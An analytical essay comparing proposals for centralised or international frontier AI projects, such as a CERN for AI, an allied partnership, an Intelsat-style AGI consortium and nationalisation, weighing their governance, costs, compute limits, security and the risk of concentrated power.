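*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) recommends a Joint Undertaking, a legal form that the EU can use to create a body with partners under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. EuroHPC, which owns the JUPITER supercomputer, already has this form. Programme directors would pay outside researchers to pursue promising ideas, and in-house teams would do work that needs secrecy or close cooperation. The first members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada, and a board of their representatives would have the final say.

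Petropoulos and colleagues take encouragement from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the leaders in early 2025 with relatively few resources. DeepSeek shows that a late entrant can catch up, but it did not need several governments to agree on its research plan.

Hoos and Irgens, who lead Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, complain that the European Commission has used CERN's name for projects that do not resemble it, such as the AI gigafactories. CERN has its own treaty, stable long-term funding and one main site. It takes only public money, and each member sends both a scientist and a political delegate to its governing council. Visiting researchers take what they learn back to their home countries.

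The criticism is fair, since companies will run the gigafactories and most of the EU's contribution is still uncertain. It also applies to the European Future AI Initiative, which relies heavily on private cash, and in part to the plan by Petropoulos and colleagues, which accepts corporate money and works within EU rules. But a new treaty would take time to negotiate, and ITER has been slow despite having one.

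### Making the companies partners

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would bring companies into the project to avoid bidding against them. His paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and firms such as Nvidia, OpenAI and the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC.

The partners would begin with a pilot that trains one frontier model. Because manufacturers would already have sold the current generation of chips, the project would promise to buy the next generation, much as the US government ordered vaccines before they existed. Every year or two, the partners would then decide whether to pay for a larger cluster.

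If the pilot went well, manufacturers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps to nobody else. The project would pass its used chips to companies when the next generation arrived. Private developers could keep training models, but with older hardware, so they would have a strong reason to join. The project could therefore gain near-exclusivity without a ban.

Under Belfield's proposal, the US government would make most decisions, while allies and companies could object or leave. Belfield models this on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts for different levels of access and for the right to bid for work. Belfield puts the F-35 programme's initial cost at $400 billion, similar to the price of a cluster that could perform 10²⁹ operations in a training run, and admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

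NASA's cargo programme is evidence that a government can get good value from companies that also invest their own money. But SpaceX was a start-up when NASA chose it. Today's leading AI companies are more like Pfizer, which could turn down public development money and the supervision that came with it. Belfield wrote in 2024, when a frontier training run cost less than $100 million. Since then, companies have shown they can raise tens of billions on their own, so they have less reason to accept a government's terms.

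The partnership would not have to recruit many researchers, because they would stay with their employers. It might still lose some because of security rules. Protecting models from foreign spies could require intrusive background checks, limits on travel, and work in windowless rooms without personal phones. Belfield expects such rules to hurt recruitment and slow research. Researchers who disliked the rules could move to companies outside the project if those companies could still train good models.

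### Contracting out and excluding others: an Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, who co-wrote the study of Intelsat, has proposed an AI project modelled on Intelsat. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes that the project pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). The project's members would agree to ban frontier training outside it.

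The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries important to chip making: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would divide the shares as follows:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders | 15% |
| Countries that obey the training limits | 10% |
| Other countries and companies that buy in | 23% |

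Voting power would depend on equity, except that companies would have no votes. The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The second condition matters because if companies bought the whole 23% and their shares did not count towards the total, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. It would then have two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the other founders could stop it. The draft treaty attached to the plan omits this condition, perhaps by mistake.

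MacAskill also suggests physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, every founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres, and each would hold part of an encrypted copy of the models. Spreading the machines out could make training less efficient. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took about twice as long to train across separate sites.

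The project would pay for training runs three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one ten times larger would cost $10 trillion, about a third of America's current GDP. The United States would pay $5.2 trillion of that. Its share of a run three times larger would be about $1.6 trillion, which is easier to imagine but would still require a government that saw AI as an emergency. MacAskill recognises this problem and would prefer to start soon, while large runs are cheaper.

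Intelsat's history supports the idea of buying from competing companies and starting with a small group of countries. It gives less support to the plan's assumption about exclusivity, because the United States protected Intelsat by controlling the rockets, and no single government controls all the steps in making advanced chips. The plan also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that China will join, so Taiwan would have no founder's vote even though the project would depend on its chipmaker, TSMC.

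MacAskill hopes that an international project would attract staff who would not work for the US government alone. That is plausible, but Intelsat offers little evidence for it, because the companies that built its satellites did their own hiring.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) mainly proposes giving other countries a say in only a few important decisions, on the grounds that this should make an international AGI project faster and more acceptable to Washington. Forethought calls the work unfinished and does not currently plan to continue it.

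### Taking over

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" devoted to "racing to and acquiring" AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The original Manhattan Project relied on willing contractors such as DuPont, although people often read the proposal as a call for a government takeover. Unlike DuPont, today's AI companies would be lending staff to a project that competed with their main business.

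An essay in Lawfare argues that Apollo would be a better model than the Manhattan Project because it was public, civilian and useful to many industries, whereas the bomb had one purpose. It argues that the United States needs to lead in many uses of AI. That is a good reason to avoid a secret military programme. But Apollo also had only one customer, so it is no better as evidence that a government can beat companies in a market.

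The US government could centralise AI without buying any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president direct the distribution of scarce supplies and require companies to accept defence contracts. If the government used the act to claim most of the available computing power, companies could not train frontier models, even though no law forbade them to. Lawyers disagree about whether the act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

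Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether centralisation is wise, but proposes seven safeguards in case it happens. A board of technical experts, with powers granted by Congress, could block the training of a new model. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and dissenters could raise concerns anonymously through a representative. Internal auditors would check how the project handled risk, while a separate team estimated the chance of catastrophe. The project would also track foreign programmes, develop ways to verify treaties, and limit what AI systems could do in its own research.

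Urgent warnings would travel through a channel modelled on CRITIC, the system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast channel helps only if the people at the top are willing to stop, so the board's legal power is probably the most important of these proposals.

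Calls for outright nationalisation came in the autumn of 2026. In October, the journalist Ackerman wrote that oligarchs should not control a "weapon of mass destruction". When readers took this as a proposal to bail out the companies' owners, Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get "$20 and bus fare".

Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would bring lawsuits and fierce political opposition. Seizure would also remove much of the staff's reason to stay, since much of their pay is in shares. Even if a government seized the chips and models, it could not easily make researchers work for it. The Manhattan Project had the same difficulty with its electricians.

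Partial government ownership, which would not put frontier AI in one public body, has had more support from people in power. President Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund. Some critics called this hypocrisy. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) pointed out that many of the people giving the government stakes in companies had spent years calling Democrats socialists.

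Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It would not put frontier AI in one public body. The bill had not become law by early December.

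### What legal exclusivity changes

The proposals differ most in what they would let companies do:

| Proposal | Who would build the models | Could companies train their own? |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | A European public laboratory | Yes |
| Allied partnership | Companies and governments together | Yes, but perhaps only with older chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | Companies under contract | Above a set size, only with permission |
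| Government takeover | The state | Probably not |

Giving one public project the exclusive right to develop frontier AI would make researchers much cheaper to hire. Suppose a company pays a researcher $2 million a year to train frontier models. If the law bans that work outside the public project, and the researcher's best alternative is ordinary software work at $500,000, the project could hire them for $600,000. But if a laboratory in a country that hasn't joined the agreement offers $1.5 million, the project would have to beat that offer. The saving therefore depends on how many countries join.

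The effect on chips would be smaller, because companies would still want them to serve customers even if they could not use them to train new frontier models. The public project would probably have to outbid them or use its legal powers to get chips first.

MacAskill's draft treaty would require anyone in a member country to get permission before using more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model. That is about 2.5 times the estimated training compute of xAI's Grok 3. Assuming the same efficiency as in Berg and Ho's estimates, a developer would need roughly 140,000 H100s for 100 days to reach that threshold. A data centre of that size is hard to hide, which would make the rule easier to enforce.

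The limit would get harder to enforce as training methods improved. If the computation needed for a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 8 × 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁷ in three years. The project could lower the limit, as the draft allows, but inspectors would then have to watch many more data centres and interfere with more ordinary research.

Controls on new chips might be easier to enforce than a limit on training. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Governments could track new chips from the factory and withhold them from anyone who broke the rules. They could do much less about the millions of chips that companies already have.

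American law would not stop China from building frontier AI, just as the US nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. MacAskill proposes offering countries that obey the training limits a share of the profits, access to models and promises to respect their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade with the project's members. That threat would matter least to China, which could build frontier AI itself, and most to countries that could not.

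Rendall and colleagues warn that a declared race could end with the other side winning, with a war, or with humans losing control of AI. In their view, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and an American crash programme could prompt it to start.

A project with no rivals has less reason to control its costs, as NASA found with the Atlas V and the Shuttle.

MacAskill's plan would keep some competition by letting companies bid for the development contract. But a company that lost the first contract could not legally train frontier models, so its best researchers would leave and its knowledge would go out of date. By the time the contract came up again, the winner might be the only credible bidder, much as Boeing became almost impossible to replace on the Space Launch System. The project could avoid this by paying two companies throughout. That would cost more,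 but it would provide a backup, as NASA's second supplier did when Boeing's Starliner failed.

### One project or several?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed the case for merging all Western AGI efforts. They were very uncertain about the overall effect, but guessed that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

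People who favour a single project often argue first that merging the companies would remove their fear of losing to a competitor, which may lead them to cut back on safety testing. The merger would also pool the companies' chips, and the project could use the resulting lead of several months to slow down when its models became dangerous.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that regulation could restrain several companies without merging them, and that competitors sometimes improve safety by examining each other's systems or trying to look more responsible. China might also respond by merging its own projects, which could eliminate the lead. Even if the lead survived, a government that had centralised AI to beat China might find it politically hard to pause. This reply is convincing about the race with China but weaker about the race between domestic companies, because it relies on regulation that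 governments may not pass in time.

One project would also have fewer systems to protect, and it could call on the state's best security experts. Suppose three companies each have an independent 10% chance of having a model stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 27%, so a single project would be safer unless its own risk was higher than that. Its risk might be higher because it would be a more valuable target and could employ more people than any one company does now. The Manhattan Project had spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, despite its exceptional secrecy. Governments could also provide or require strong security at several companies, but staff there would then face the same unpopular working conditions.

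Another, democratic argument is that a public project would answer to elected governments rather than shareholders, at least in principle. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and that Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. An international project would be harder to keep secret, because its members would demand information from one another. MacAskill also expects them to insist on checks and balances, since each would fear domination by the others.

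The main argument against a single project is that it could become too powerful for anyone to check. Without competitors, it would have little commercial reason to sell its best models to the public. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly trained a model to serve a particular leader. In the worst case, a small group could use the technology to seize permanent control.

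A government could try to limit the project's power by letting many companies adapt and sell its models and by forbidding it to lobby or buy media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this would be enough, because the project's leaders could abandon the rules once they became powerful. A monopoly can also mistreat its customers without losing them to a competitor.

Belfield answers that power is already concentrated, so the change might be from about four projects to one. That is true, but the step from two projects to one is the most dangerous, because it leaves customers and worried employees with no other good laboratory to go to.

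Critics also expect a single project to be slow and bureaucratic. Companies can try different ideas, while a public body may choose one approach for everybody. A well-run project can fund several approaches, as the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed did, but both had a clear goal and a short deadline. People who think AI is advancing too quickly might welcome some delay, though less so if it let a less careful foreign project take the lead.

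A single project could also make one mistake that affected everyone. If it misjudged the safety of a model, independent laboratories might lack the equipment or knowledge to notice. Hastings-Woodhouse would reduce this risk by giving each approach to safety research its own team. The Centre for Future Generations adds that private companies mostly copy one another, so having several may not provide much protection either, because they could all fail together. Separate companies still have a reason to expose each other's failures, while teams under the same leadership may not.

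MacAskill tentatively favours an international project, while Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralising. They partly have different projects in mind. Hadshar and Davidson assume a single Western project would be close to the US government, while MacAskill's design tries to limit American control over the most important decisions. MacAskill also worries about concentrated power and bureaucracy, so the disagreement is largely about whether a treaty could restrain the United States once it had AGI on its own soil.

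### Leaving AI with companies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejects government control altogether. Thierer argues that every revolution in information technology has brought calls for central management in the name of safety, jobs or sharing wealth. That history is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but they have not always been mistaken. Intelsat, for instance, built a working global network under government protection.

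Bostrom offers a compromise in which companies develop AGI under government regulation and people anywhere can buy their shares. Foreign governments, including America's rivals, could also invest, perhaps up to 20% each. The host government would promise not to nationalise the companies or impose punitive taxes on them. Foreign investors would then have a reason to want the project to succeed, and slightly less reason to race against or sabotage it. Governments could adopt the model quickly because it requires little new public money and resembles the present situation.

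Bostrom argues that this would also be fairer than an American takeover, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live outside the United States. He uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, while worldwide share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

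Both arrangements are very unequal, and comparing the two figures reveals little about control. In Bostrom's example, some shares have one vote each and others have 1,000. If founders held 1% of all shares, with 1,000 votes each, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have about 91% of the votes. A company with widely spread ownership could therefore have very concentrated control.

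Bostrom does not say whether there should be one such company or several. In the single-company version, governments could restrict competitors' access to chips and let the company buy those competitors. It would then have much the same protection from rivals as a public monopoly, but its profits would go to shareholders.
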